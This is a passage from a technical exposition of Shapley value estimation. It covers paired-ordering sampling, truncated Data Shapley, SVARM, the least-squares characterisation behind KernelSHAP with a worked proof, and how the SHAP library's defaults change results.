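Illés and Kerényi (2019), in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling*, asked whether another way of pairing orderings might work better than reversal. They proved that any one-to-one rule for turning one ordering into another leaves the estimate unbiased and consistent, so one can look for the rule that gives the most negative correlation. ("Ergodic" means that the sample average converges to the true mean even though the draws are dependent.) Their algorithm takes a trial sample of orderings and, for each pair of positions, measures the covariance between a player's contributions before and after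 swapping the players in those positions. It then combines swaps, starting with the lowest covariance.

One of their test games has 100 players in a ring around a central supply. A link between a player and the supply costs 101, a link between neighbours costs 1, and v(S) is the cost of the cheapest network that supplies everyone in S. A player who arrives before both neighbours adds 101, and one who arrives between them adds 1. One who arrives after both usually adds −99, because two cheap links replace an expensive one. Reversing the order exchanges the first case with the third. The correlation between a player's contributions in an ordering and in its reverse is −0.985, which cuts the variance to 1.5 per cent of its value under independent sampling. The correlation is not exactly −1 only because the last player to arrive adds 1 instead of −99.

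In this game, the search used considerable computation to find something close to plain reversal. With 1,000 trial orderings and a total budget equivalent to 4 million, the standard deviation was 43 per cent lower than with independent sampling. With a budget of 1.7 million, the search took 98 per cent of the budget, and the standard deviation was more than three times that of independent sampling.

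No rule for pairing orderings helps much in voting games. With 100 equal voters, each is pivotal in 1 per cent of orderings. At best, a rule can prevent a voter from being pivotal in both halves of a pair, which rarely happens anyway, so the correlation between the halves can't fall below −1/99. The method also gained almost nothing on one of the eight test games, which had the 51 players and 538 votes of the Electoral College. That was the first game to which anyone applied sampling, and it is one of the hardest to improve.

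Sampling each ordering together with its reverse works well for machine-learning models. Mitchell and colleagues compared it with independent orderings, stratification and two versions of Owen's method on six tabular data sets, explaining ten predictions on each. The models were boosted decision trees, for which they could compute the exact Shapley values. Reversed pairs were the most accurate of these methods in every experiment.

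They then tried to improve on it by spreading larger sets of orderings evenly. Orderings can be represented as points on a sphere, with each ordering opposite its reverse. Their orthogonal method picks n − 1 random directions at right angles to one another and uses the orderings nearest to each direction and its opposite. Each ordering is still uniformly random on its own, so the estimate remains unbiased. With enough samples, the method was more accurate than reversed pairs on all six data sets. Two other methods, which optimise the spread directly, did well with 8 and 10 features but worse than reversed pairs with 90 and 107. One of them took 242 seconds just to choose 1,000 orderings of 200 players.

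These comparisons measure the average error over all features. Some users want to identify only the few most important players, and *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) reports that the best methods for one task are not necessarily the best for the other.

### Stopping an ordering early

When the players are training examples, the last evaluations in an ordering take the most computation, since they train models on nearly all the data. They are often also the least informative, because one more example hardly changes a model already trained on thousands. In *Data Shapley* (2019), Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou therefore stop evaluating an ordering once v of the current coalition is within a chosen tolerance of v of the grand coalition. Their algorithm records a marginal contribution of zero for every remaining player and starts a new ordering. If a model trained on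 1,000 of 10,000 examples is already within the tolerance, this avoids nine-tenths of the training runs, including all the largest.

Truncation introduces a bias. The contributions omitted from each ordering must sum to less than the tolerance in absolute value, so the total credit is nearly right, but the error for a single player can be larger. One omitted example might raise accuracy by 5 points and the next lower it by 5, and both would count as zero. A player can appear late in some orderings and early in others, so averaging reduces its error but does not remove it, and drawing more orderings with the same tolerance does not reduce the bias.

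Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*, use the same diminishing returns to decide how often to sample each coalition size. They show that for many learning algorithms, the effect of adding one example to s others is at most c/s for some constant c. Their method samples coalitions of size s in numbers proportional to 1/s², so it concentrates on small coalitions, whereas Maleki and colleagues' allocation favours large ones. The two methods make opposite assumptions about the coalition sizes at which contributions vary most, so neither is right for every game.

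With c = 1, 10,000 examples, an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula of Watson and colleagues gives about 64,000 coalitions of size 1, about 640 of size 10, and on average fewer than one of any size above 253. The total for one player is about 106,000, far more than the 18,445 orderings that Hoeffding's inequality requires for one player. But the sampled coalitions together contain about 630,000 training examples, compared with some 92 million for the coalitions that precede the player in those orderings. The saving therefore comes from training on smaller coalitions, and would disappear if every evaluation took the same time.

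### Using each evaluation for more players

All of these methods estimate differences, and each difference helps estimate only one player's Shapley value. Permutation sampling is less wasteful because it uses most evaluations twice. In the ordering 1, 2, 3, it uses v(12) to compute the contributions of players 2 and 3, but not of player 1, although v(12) also appears in the formula for φ₁. In a game with 100 players, each coalition's value appears in the formulas for all 100 Shapley values, but the method uses each evaluation for at most two of them.

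Another approach splits the formula into two averages and estimates them from separate samples, rather than sampling differences. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of v over coalitions that contain i minus the average over coalitions that do not, where each average gives every available coalition size the same total weight. Any evaluated coalition can then contribute to the first average for its members and to the second for everyone else.

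Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia introduced this idea in 2023 under the name maximum sample reuse. They used it for a different measure, the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every coalition rather than to every coalition size. To estimate it, one samples many coalitions, tossing a fair coin to decide whether each player is included, and evaluates v on each coalition. Each player's estimate is the mean of v over the coalitions with that player minus the mean over those without, so every evaluation is used in the estimates for all n players.

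The same sample does not work directly for the Shapley value. Large coalitions are more likely than small ones to contain a given player i, so giving sizes equal weight among the coalitions that contain i requires drawing size s with probability proportional to 1/s. Doing the same for the coalitions without i requires a probability proportional to 1/(n − s), and no single set of probabilities meets both requirements.

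SVARM, the algorithm in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023), therefore draws two coalitions at a time, one from each distribution. It uses the first to update the positive average of every member and the second to update the negative average of every non-member. With 100 players, each evaluation updates about 19 of these averages in expectation. The paper proves that the estimates are unbiased and bounds their variance. Unlike permutation estimates, they may not sum to the correct total.

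Reuse increases the variance per sample. The values v(S with i) and v(S) usually rise and fall together, so subtracting them for the same S cancels much of their variation, whereas none of it cancels with two unrelated coalitions. For player 1 in the running game, the positive part has mean 11 and variance 29, and the negative part has mean 2 and variance 8. The difference still averages 9, but its variance is 37, compared with 9 for a marginal contribution.

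Whether the extra updates make up for this depends on the game and n. With equal budgets, SVARM has the lower variance if splitting multiplies the variance of one sample by less than about n/(2Hₙ), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This threshold is about 10 for 100 players and 67 for 1,000. For the three players of the running game, it is below 1, so SVARM cannot have the lower variance.

Splitting can be very inefficient, as an additive game shows. Suppose each of 100 players always adds 1, so v(S) is the size of S. One ordering gives every Shapley value exactly, but the two parts each have a variance of about 833 because the sampled coalitions differ in size. Reducing the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.1 would take about 167,000 samples of each part for every player.

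Stratifying by size removes this source of variance. The second algorithm in the SVARM paper keeps a separate pair of averages for each player and coalition size, then combines them with equal weights. In the additive game, all coalitions of one size have the same value, so a single sample in each stratum gives the exact answer. Stratifying also removes the conflict between the two sampling distributions, so one evaluated coalition can update all n players, as in maximum sample reuse. The remaining variance comes from differences among coalitions of the same size, which can still be large if a few players matter much more than the rest.

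## Shapley values as the solution of a quadratic program, 1988

Regression, like splitting the Shapley formula into two averages, uses each evaluation for every player. It looks for the additive function closest to v. An additive function assigns a fixed number xᵢ to each player i, and its value for a coalition is v(none) plus the sum of the members' numbers. Describing it takes only n numbers, compared with 2ⁿ for v.

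In 1988, Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau showed that if one measures closeness in the right way, the numbers in the closest additive function are the Shapley values. Write Δ for v(all) − v(none) and x(S) for the sum of xᵢ over the members of S. The Shapley values are the unique solution of this problem:

minimise Σ w(s) × ( v(S) − v(none) − x(S) )²

subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = Δ

The sum runs over all coalitions of size 1 to n − 1, s is the size of S, and the weights are

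w(s) = 1 / ( C(n, s) × s × (n − s) )

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. This function w is the Shapley kernel. It is undefined for the empty and grand coalitions, because the formula would divide by zero. The additive function must match v exactly on those two, which some authors express by giving them infinite weight.

A quadratic program is an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Here each term of the objective is the square of a linear expression in x, and the efficiency constraint is a single linear equation. The square of a linear expression is convex, and so is any sum of such squares with positive weights. The problem is therefore convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

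In *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*, Dragan credits M. Keane with solving this kind of program earlier, in 1968. Keane's objective measured how far each coalition's excess, v(S) − x(S), lies from the average excess. If the weights depend only on coalition size, his version has the same solution as the 1988 program, because every x that satisfies the constraint has the same average excess.

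### The proof

The following proof is close to that of Musco and Witter, but uses a Lagrange multiplier where they remove the constraint by projection.

**The matrix.** Multiplying out the squares gives

Σ Mᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ − 2 Σ bᵢ xᵢ + a constant

where Mᵢⱼ is the total weight of the coalitions that contain both i and j, and bᵢ is the sum of w(s) × (v(S) − v(none)) over the coalitions that contain i. On the diagonal, Mᵢᵢ is the total weight of the coalitions that contain i.

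The weights depend only on size, so all off-diagonal entries equal the same number c. A diagonal entry is larger than c by the total weight of the coalitions that contain i but not j. There are C(n − 2, s − 1) such coalitions of size s, since the other s − 1 members come from the remaining n − 2 players. Writing out the factorials shows that

C(n − 2, s − 1) × w(s) = 1 / ( n(n − 1) )

for every s. The n − 1 sizes therefore add up to 1/n, and M is 1/n times the identity matrix plus c times the matrix of ones.

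**The Lagrange condition.** At the minimum, the objective must have the same partial derivative with respect to every xᵢ. If two of the derivatives differed, moving a little credit from one player to the other would reduce the objective without changing the total. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is 2(xᵢ/n + cΔ − bᵢ). Since cΔ is the same for all players, xᵢ must equal n bᵢ plus a constant, and the efficiency constraint determines that constant. With b̄ for the average of the bᵢ, the solution is

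xᵢ = Δ/n + n (bᵢ − b̄)

**The coefficients.** It remains to show that this is the classical formula. A coalition S contributes to the b of each of its s members, so it contributes s/n times as much to b̄. In n(bᵢ − b̄), the coefficient of v(S) is therefore w(s)(n − s) if i belongs to S and −w(s)s if it does not. Since w(s) = (s − 1)!(n − s − 1)!/n!, these are equal to

(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n! and −s!(n − s − 1)!/n!

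which are the coefficients of v(S) in φᵢ. The terms in v(none) cancel within n(bᵢ − b̄), because every player belongs to coalitions of the same total weight. The remaining part, Δ/n, gives the grand coalition a coefficient of 1/n and the empty coalition −1/n, as the classical formula also does. So xᵢ = φᵢ.

**Uniqueness.** Let F(x) be the objective, and let x be any other set of credits with the correct total. The differences xᵢ − φᵢ then sum to zero, so the part of M made of ones has no effect on them. The first-order terms vanish too, because all the partial derivatives at φ are equal. What remains is

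F(x) = F(φ) + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − φᵢ)²

Every x other than φ therefore has a larger objective.

### The running game by regression

With three players, w(1) = 1/(3 × 1 × 2) and w(2) = 1/(3 × 2 × 1), so all six intermediate coalitions have a weight of 1/6. The coalitions that contain player 1 are worth 6, 12 and 6, which gives b₁ = 24/6 = 4. In the same way, b₂ = (0 + 12 + 6)/6 = 3 and b₃ = (0 + 6 + 6)/6 = 2. Their average is 3 and Δ/n is 6, so

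φ = (6 + 3 × 1, 6 + 3 × 0, 6 − 3 × 1) = (9, 6, 3)

as before. The fit is not especially close:

| Coalition | v | Additive fit | v minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 1, 2 | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| 1, 3 | 6 | 12 | −6 |
| 2, 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |

The additive function overestimates the value of every coalition in the table. Both interactions in this game are positive, and only the grand coalition benefits from both, but the constraint requires the credits to add up to the grand coalition's full value of 18.

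In the table, the Lagrange condition means that the errors of the coalitions containing a given player have the same sum for every player. For player 1, the errors are −3, −3 and −6, which sum to −12, and the sum is also −12 for players 2 and 3. If one player had a higher sum than another, shifting some credit to the player with the higher sum would improve the fit. *Individual weighted excess and least square values* similarly characterises the solutions of such programs as the credits that minimise the variance of the players' weighted excesses.

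Without the constraint, the best fit to the same six coalitions would be (6.6, 3.6, 0.6), which sums to only 10.8. The constraint adds the missing 7.2 in equal shares of 2.4 per player. In general, the constraint sets the total, and the regression sets the differences between players.

Solving the program exactly takes all eight evaluations, as many as the classical formula. Since 2017, KernelSHAP has instead used the theorem to fit a regression to a sample of the coalitions.

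### Why the smallest and largest coalitions weigh most

The three-player game doesn't show how the kernel varies with coalition size, because sizes 1 and 2 have equal weight. With four players, the weights are 1/12 for sizes 1 and 3 and 1/24 for size 2. A single-player coalition therefore has twice the weight of a coalition of half the players when n = 4. It has 70 times the weight when n = 10 and 48,620 times when n = 20.

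The reason is that the kernel gives every coalition size the same influence on the difference between any two players' values. By the solution above, φᵢ − φⱼ = n(bᵢ − bⱼ). A coalition that contains both i and j adds the same amount to bᵢ and bⱼ, and one that contains neither adds nothing to either, so the difference depends only on coalitions that contain exactly one of them. The proof showed that the coalitions of size s that contain i but not j have a total weight of 1/(n(n − 1)), whatever s is. That total is divided among many coalitions when s is near n/2, but when s = 1 it all goes to the single coalition {i}.

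Similarly, the denominator in the formula for w, C(n, s) × s × (n − s), is the number of ways to choose a coalition of size s, one of its members, and one player outside it.

Fitting the running game to one coalition size at a time, while keeping the constraint, shows the equal influence in numbers. The single-player coalitions alone give (10, 4, 4), because each player receives their own value of 6, 0 or 0 plus an equal share of the remaining 12. The pairs alone give (8, 8, 2). The average of these two solutions is (9, 6, 3). For any game, the Shapley values are the plain average of the n − 1 single-size solutions. Other weights that depend only on size produce an unequally weighted average, so the Shapley kernel is the only such weighting, up to a constant factor, that gives the Shapley values for every game.

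Extreme sizes also have more weight in total, not only per coalition. All coalitions of size s together weigh 1/(s(n − s)), which for ten players is 1/9 at size 1 and 1/25 at size 5. This is consistent with the classical formula, which gives every size the same total weight, because a single-player coalition separates only 9 pairs of players, while a coalition of five separates 25. Each pair must get the same total weight from both sizes, so the size that separates fewer pairs per coalition needs more total weight.

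### The projection picture

The values of v for the 2ⁿ − 2 intermediate coalitions can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, which is six for the running game. The squared distance between two points in this space is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates, weighted by the kernel. The additive functions with the correct total form a flat surface of n − 1 dimensions, which is a plane for three players. Minimising the objective finds the point on this surface nearest to v. The line from v to that point meets the surface at a right angle, so the Shapley values are the projection of v onto the surface.

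The equation used to prove uniqueness is then Pythagoras' theorem. In the running game, the squared distance from v to the projection is (9 + 36 + 9 + 9 + 36 + 9)/6 = 18. The squared distance from v to the equal split (6, 6, 6) is 24. The difference of 6 is the squared distance between the projection and the equal split, (3² + 0² + 3²)/3.

If v is additive, it already lies on the surface, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The projection of the sum of two games is the sum of their projections, which is the additivity axiom. Faigle and Grabisch (2019) derive both properties for a large class of least-squares problems in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Game*.

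The picture also shows that games with the same Shapley values can lie at different distances from the surface. The additive game in which the players are worth 9, 6 and 3 has the same Shapley values as the running game, but its distance is zero. The distance measures how much of v an additive function cannot reproduce. Reducing it requires fitting a richer function, such as a polynomial with terms for pairs of players.

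The most useful fact for estimation is that the factor 1/n is the same in every direction along the surface. In matrix terms, Musco and Witter state that all nonzero singular values of the quadratic form equal 1/n after they project out the constraint. If the objective at x exceeds the minimum by some amount, the squared error in the Shapley values is exactly n times that amount, so a solution that nearly minimises the full objective is also close to φ when n is not too large. In an ordinary regression with strongly correlated inputs, by contrast, a fit can be almost as good as the best one and still have very different coefficients.

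### Other weights give other values

If the weights are some other function α(s) of coalition size, the same steps give

xᵢ = Δ/n + (bᵢ − b̄)/D

where α replaces w in the definition of bᵢ, and D is the sum of C(n − 2, s − 1) × α(s) over the sizes 1 to n − 1. For the Shapley kernel, D = 1/n. Charnes and his co-authors solved the program for all positive weights of this kind and obtained the Shapley value as a special case. Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998), in *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games*, studied the solutions as a family and gave them the name in their title.

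Weighting all coalition sizes equally gives the Shapley values with three players, because the Shapley kernel is the same for coalitions of one and two players, but not with four or more. An example is a four-player game in which player 1 alone is worth 1 and every other coalition, including the grand coalition, is worth 0. The Shapley kernel gives player 1 a credit of 1/4, the Shapley value, while equal weights give 3/16. In both cases the other three players receive equal negative credits, so that the total is 0.

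Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, object that Ruiz and colleagues were too general in claiming a unique solution for any weights. If all the weights are zero, for instance, every x with the right total is equally good. When the weights depend only on size, the formula for D shows that the solution is unique as long as D is positive, even if one size has a negative weight.

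The Banzhaf value, which weights all of a player's marginal contributions equally, comes from an even simpler regression. Hammer and Holzman showed that fitting an additive function with a free constant term to all 2ⁿ coalitions, with equal weights and no efficiency constraint, gives the Banzhaf values as coefficients. For the running game, the constant is −3 and the coefficients are 9, 6 and 3. These coefficients match the Shapley values because the game has no three-player interaction, and the Banzhaf and Shapley values both split a two-player interaction equally. If the constant were fixed at v(none) = 0, the coefficients would be 7.5, 4.5 and 1.5, which are neither Banzhaf nor Shapley values.

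The Banzhaf and Shapley values differ in a game with a three-way interaction. If the grand coalition of three players is worth 6 and every other coalition is worth 0, each player's marginal contribution is 6 to the pair of other players and 0 to the three smaller coalitions. The Banzhaf value is therefore 1.5 for each player, a total of 4.5, while the Shapley value is 2 for each. In the quadratic program, every bᵢ is 0 in this game, so each player receives only an equal share of Δ.

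Faigle and Grabisch show that any rule that is linear in v and leaves additive games unchanged solves some least-squares problem, so minimising a squared distance is not much of an argument for any particular rule. The reason to prefer the Shapley kernel is that it returns the Shapley values. The theorem adds a way to compute these values, but the reason to want them is still the axioms.

### Reconciling the constants

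Published versions of the kernel differ by constant factors. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the objective by that number and leaves its minimum where it was, so these versions all have the same solution. For four players, the common ones are:

| Form of the weight | Sizes 1 and 3 | Size 2 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / ( C(n, s) s (n − s) ) | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/4 |
| (n − 1) / ( C(n, s) s (n − s) ) | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
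| Scaled so that the weights of all coalitions sum to 1 | 1/11 | 1/22 | 3/11 |
| 1 / C(n − 2, s − 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 3 |

Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, define the kernel with n − 1 in the numerator and then scale it to sum to 1, so the weights are probabilities for drawing a random coalition. Each diagonal entry of M is then the probability that the random coalition contains a given player. This probability is 1/2 for any number of players, because a coalition and its complement are equally likely.

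The constant matters only in the explicit solution. The factor n in φᵢ = Δ/n + n(bᵢ − b̄) is 1/D for the first row of the table. With probabilities as weights, the factor for four players is 11/3 instead of 4. Combining the b from one row with the factor from another gives wrong values that still sum to Δ.

Both versions of the work by Faigle and Grabisch give the weight for the Shapley value as C(n − 2, s − 1), when it should be the reciprocal. With three players this makes no difference, since both expressions equal 1 for coalitions of sizes 1 and 2. With four players, the error is more than a constant factor, because the printed weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1 instead of 2 : 1 : 2. In the game where the coalition {1} is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0, the printed weights give player 1 a value of 1/8, half the correct Shapley value.

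## KernelSHAP: solving the program from a sample, 2017

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the quadratic program of 1988 in a different way. They started from LIME, a method for explaining single predictions, and found that using the Shapley kernel makes it return Shapley values. Their estimator, KernelSHAP, solves the program from a sample of coalitions and works for any model the analyst can run.

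### From LIME to the Shapley kernel

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and his co-authors published LIME in 2016. It explains a prediction by switching parts of the input off, running the model on each altered input, and fitting a linear function to the outputs. In a text the parts are words, and switching one off sets its count to zero. In an image they are patches of neighbouring pixels, and switching one off replaces it with an average of its neighbours. The parts that stay on form a coalition, so LIME also fits an additive function to v:

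minimise Σ π(S) × ( v(S) − x₀ − x(S) )² + a penalty for complexity

Here x₀ is a constant, x(S) is the sum of the members' credits, and π(S) is the weight of coalition S. LIME's designers chose the weights and the penalty by judgement. They wanted a function that is accurate close to the input, so they gave more weight to coalitions that leave most of the input unchanged.

Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of this form, a constant plus one number per feature. They proposed three properties for such explanations:

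- Local accuracy: the constant and the credits add up to the model's output for the input. This is the efficiency axiom.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input itself, such as a word that does not occur in the text, gets no credit.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that each of a feature's marginal contributions rises or stays the same, the feature's credit does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1, based on Young's 1985 characterisation, states that only the Shapley values have all three properties. If the claim is right, LIME can have the properties only by returning Shapley values, which it does not do with hand-chosen weights. Theorem 2 gives settings under which LIME does return them: squared error, no penalty, and the Shapley kernel as the weights, in the version with n − 1 in the numerator. Their intuition was that the classical formula is a difference of means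 and a mean is a least-squares estimate, so a regression with the right weights should reproduce the formula.

Lundberg and Lee report in a footnote that, while preparing the paper, they discovered an equivalent constrained minimisation in econometrics, citing the 1988 work of Charnes and his co-authors. The characterisation therefore predates their paper, but the link to LIME and the use of a sampled version to explain predictions were new.

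Unlike LIME's weights, the Shapley kernel does not decline with distance from the input. It gives a coalition with only one feature present the same weight as a coalition with only one feature missing, although the first is about as far from the input as a coalition can be. Suppose that in the running game the weights do decline, from 1 for the grand coalition, halving with each player removed, to 1/8 for the empty coalition. With a free constant and no penalty, the best fit has credits of (10, 8, 4) and a constant of −5.33. The credits and constant add up to 16.67 instead of 18, so local accuracy fails, and player 2's credit is closer to player 1's than in the Shapley values (9, 6, 3). LIME's weights follow a different curve, but any weights that favour large coalitions this way will generally distort the credits.

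KernelSHAP and LIME are otherwise so similar that Xplique, a software library for explaining neural networks, builds KernelSHAP from LIME. Its documentation page, *Kernel Shap*, describes the method as LIME with a particular choice of perturbation, weights and linear model.

### The algorithm

To explain one prediction with a budget of m evaluations, KernelSHAP proceeds as follows:

1. Compute v(all), the model's output for the input, and v(none), its average output over the background data.
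2. Draw a coalition size s between 1 and n − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), then choose s players at random. Repeat until the budget runs out.
3. Evaluate v for each sampled coalition by filling in the absent features from every background row, running the model and averaging the outputs.
4. Find the credits x that minimise the sum of (v(S) − v(none) − x(S))² over the sample, subject to the constraint that they add up to Δ = v(all) − v(none).

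*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) points out that drawing the size first avoids listing all 2ⁿ coalitions. There are C(n, s) coalitions of size s, so each one's probability is proportional to its Shapley kernel weight. The sampling accounts for these weights, so every draw counts equally in step 4. A coalition drawn twice counts twice but needs only one evaluation. Weighting the distinct coalitions by the kernel instead would ignore that the sample already favours those with high kernel weights. Olsen and Jullum found that this performs poorly unless the sample contains nearly all coalitions.

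Step 3 determines which Shapley values the method estimates. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function, but they assume independent features to make the computation practical, and under that assumption the conditional value function equals the marginal one.

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives an example of the impossible inputs that can result. A table of loan applications has a column for the applicant's age and a column for life stage, which depends only on age. To explain why a 35-year-old was refused, KernelSHAP fills in the absent columns from a 63-year-old's row and runs the model on a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". Life stage was the main driver of the prediction, with a credit of 0.23. When Lee and colleagues allowed only combinations consistent with the database, its credit fell to zero and age became the main driver. They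 used every coalition and every background row in both cases, so more samples would not have changed either result.

### Two infinite weights and three ways to handle them

Lundberg and Lee give the empty and grand coalitions infinite weight, so the fitted function matches v exactly on both. Software cannot run a regression with infinite weights, so it uses one of three substitutes. A small sample from the running game can show how they work. It contains the coalitions {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2}, with values 6, 0, 0 and 12.

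One can give the two coalitions a very large weight and fit the constant along with the credits, though the constraints then hold only approximately. A demonstration notebook in the documentation of SHAP, the Python library that accompanies the paper, uses a weight of 10,000, and Olsen and Jullum mention a million. In the example, with a weight of 10,000 for each of the two and 1 for each sampled coalition, the fitted function misses v(none) and v(all) by less than 0.001. A larger weight reduces this gap but makes the calculation more vulnerable to rounding error, because the matrix then mixes very large and very small numbers.

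The alternative that Lundberg and Lee recommend is to eliminate two variables. The constant must equal v(none), and the last player's credit must be whatever the other credits leave over. In the example, x₃ = 18 − x₁ − x₂, and substituting this leaves four squared errors in two unknowns:

(6 − x₁)² + (0 − x₂)² + (0 − 18 + x₁ + x₂)² + (12 − x₁ − x₂)²

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 36 and 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 30. The solution is x₁ = 9.6 and x₂ = 3.6, which leaves x₃ = 4.8.

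Finally, one can keep all n credits and impose the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, as Covert and Lee do. Represent each sampled coalition by a column z of n zeros and ones, with a one for every member. Let A be the average of z zᵀ over the sample, b the average of z × (v(S) − v(none)), and 1 a column of ones. The solution is

x = A⁻¹b + A⁻¹1 × (Δ − 1ᵀA⁻¹b) / (1ᵀA⁻¹1)

The first term, A⁻¹b, is the best fit without the sum constraint, and the second distributes the amount by which its total falls short of Δ. For the four coalitions, leaving out the factor 1/4 in A and b because it cancels,

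A = [2 1 0; 1 2 0; 0 0 1] and b = (18, 12, 0)

where semicolons separate the rows of A. Players 1 and 2 each occur in two of the coalitions and in one of them together, and player 3 occurs once, alone. Then A⁻¹b = (8, 2, 0), which sums to 10, so 8 remains to be distributed. A⁻¹1 is (1/3, 1/3, 1), so the shares of the 8 are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 3. The estimate is

(8, 2, 0) + (1.6, 1.6, 4.8) = (9.6, 3.6, 4.8)

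as before, compared with the true (9, 6, 3).

When all coalitions are available, the players receive equal shares of the shortfall. In this sample, player 3 receives three times as much as either of the others because it appears in only one sampled coalition. Raising its credit worsens the fit to that coalition, while raising player 1's or player 2's worsens the fit to two. The sample also lacks {2, 3}, the only intermediate coalition in which players 2 and 3 produce anything together. As with permutation sampling, the individual credits are wrong but add up to the correct total of 18.

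The matrix formula fails for some samples that elimination can handle. If the sample contains only {1} and {2}, player 3's row of A is all zeros and A has no inverse, but elimination gives (6, 0, 12). For other samples, no method can find a unique answer. The coalitions {3} and {1, 2} determine x₃ but not the split between players 1 and 2, because neither coalition contains one of them without the other. With the constraint, a unique answer for n players requires at least n − 1 coalitions.

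If a game is additive, the true φ fits every coalition with no error, so any sample that determines the credits returns them exactly. With 100 players, the regression needs only 99 well-chosen coalitions plus the empty and full coalitions, whereas splitting the Shapley formula into two averages is very inefficient for such games. KernelSHAP's sampling error comes entirely from the part of v that an additive function cannot reproduce. This is a considerable advantage if trained models are mostly additive, as those that Musco and Witter measured were.

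### The cost in model runs and in algebra

Evaluating m coalitions with B background rows takes m × B runs of the model. Building A then takes about m × n² multiplications, and solving the equations takes about n³ more. Lundberg and Lee count each coalition as a single step and give a complexity of order 2ⁿ + n³ for the regression over all coalitions.

Evaluating the coalitions nearly always takes longer than solving the regression. With 100 features, 2,248 coalitions and 100 background rows, the model runs 224,800 times, while the algebra takes about 23 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on a laptop. With 10,000 training examples as players, the algebra takes roughly 10¹² steps, which can be done in minutes, but the regression needs at least 9,999 evaluations, each of which trains a model.

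Explaining many predictions with the same coalitions saves some of the algebra, since A depends only on which coalitions are in the sample. Olsen and Jullum note that the matrix that converts coalition values into credits is the same for every prediction, so it only has to be computed once. The model still has to be run separately for each prediction.

### What the SHAP library does

Few people write the regression themselves. The version they run differs from the algorithm above in several ways, some of which change the answer.

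The documentation of SHAP gives a default budget of 2n + 2,048 evaluations per prediction. Compared with the number of coalitions other than the empty and grand ones, that is:

| Features | Coalitions | Default budget | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,022 | 2,068 | all |
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,070 | all |
| 12 | 4,094 | 2,072 | 51% |
| 15 | 32,766 | 2,078 | 6% |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 2,088 | 0.2% |

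Up to 11 features, then, the default evaluates every coalition and there is no sampling error.

For larger games, the library includes all coalitions of certain sizes before drawing others at random. Olsen and Jullum found that version 0.46.0 begins with the smallest and largest sizes. It includes every coalition of sizes s and n − s if random draws with the remaining budget would be expected to produce each one at least once.

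With 10 features and a budget of 100 evaluations, a given single-feature coalition has a probability of 0.0196 per draw. It would appear about twice in 100 draws on average, so the library includes all 20 coalitions of sizes 1 and 9. That leaves 80 evaluations for sizes 2 to 8. Among these sizes, a given coalition of size 2 has a probability of 0.00404 per draw and would appear only 0.32 times in 80 draws on average, so the library draws the other 80 coalitions at random. The 20 coalitions of sizes 1 and 9 keep their kernel weights, which make up 39 per cent of the total. The other 61 per cent is divided among the random coalitions in proportion to how often each was drawn.

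This removes the sampling error from the coalition sizes where each coalition has the most weight. It also reduces the number of draws needed, because random sampling would keep returning the same few high-weight coalitions. In a test with 20 features, collecting every coalition took about 81 million draws on average with random sampling in complementary pairs, compared with 2.3 million with the library's scheme.

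During the random stage, the library adds the complement of each coalition it draws, unless the coalition contains exactly half of the players. Olsen and Jullum could not tell whether the exception is deliberate. They also found that the library stops after four times as many draws as it has evaluations left, so if many draws are duplicates, it can finish with fewer coalitions than the budget allows.

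The library then selects features with the lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the credits and so sets many of them to exactly zero. This departs from Theorem 2, which requires that there be no penalty. A second regression, without the penalty, estimates the credits of the features the lasso keeps. Until version 0.47.0, the library did this by default only if the sample covered less than 20 per cent of the coalitions, which with the default budget meant 14 features or more. Since then, the default has been to keep ten features.

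An analyst with 11 features who accepts both defaults therefore evaluates every coalition, which is enough to compute the exact Shapley values, but still gets a credit of zero for at least one feature. The credits must add up to Δ, so the dropped feature's share goes to the others. If one keeps only players 1 and 2 in the running game, the full regression returns (10.5, 7.5, 0), with player 3's credit split equally between them. Dropping features can be sensible when most of them contribute nothing. But for a model that relies a little on each of 30 features, the output no longer estimates all 30 Shapley values, even with more evaluations. Anyone who wants Shapley values for more than ten features should change the setting, which is easy to do.

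The user chooses the background data. The documentation suggests the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference row or a k-means summary for larger ones. K-means is a clustering method that replaces many rows with a few cluster centres. Using fewer rows reduces the number of model runs but also changes v. The two background rows used earlier, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), gave marginal Shapley values of (4.5, 3, 1.5). Replacing them with their centre, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), gives (5.25, 4.5, 2.25), and the total rises from 9 to 12. For a linear model, the centre would have given the same values as the two rows. Lundberg and Lee also list this shortcut, as an approximation that assumes the model is linear.

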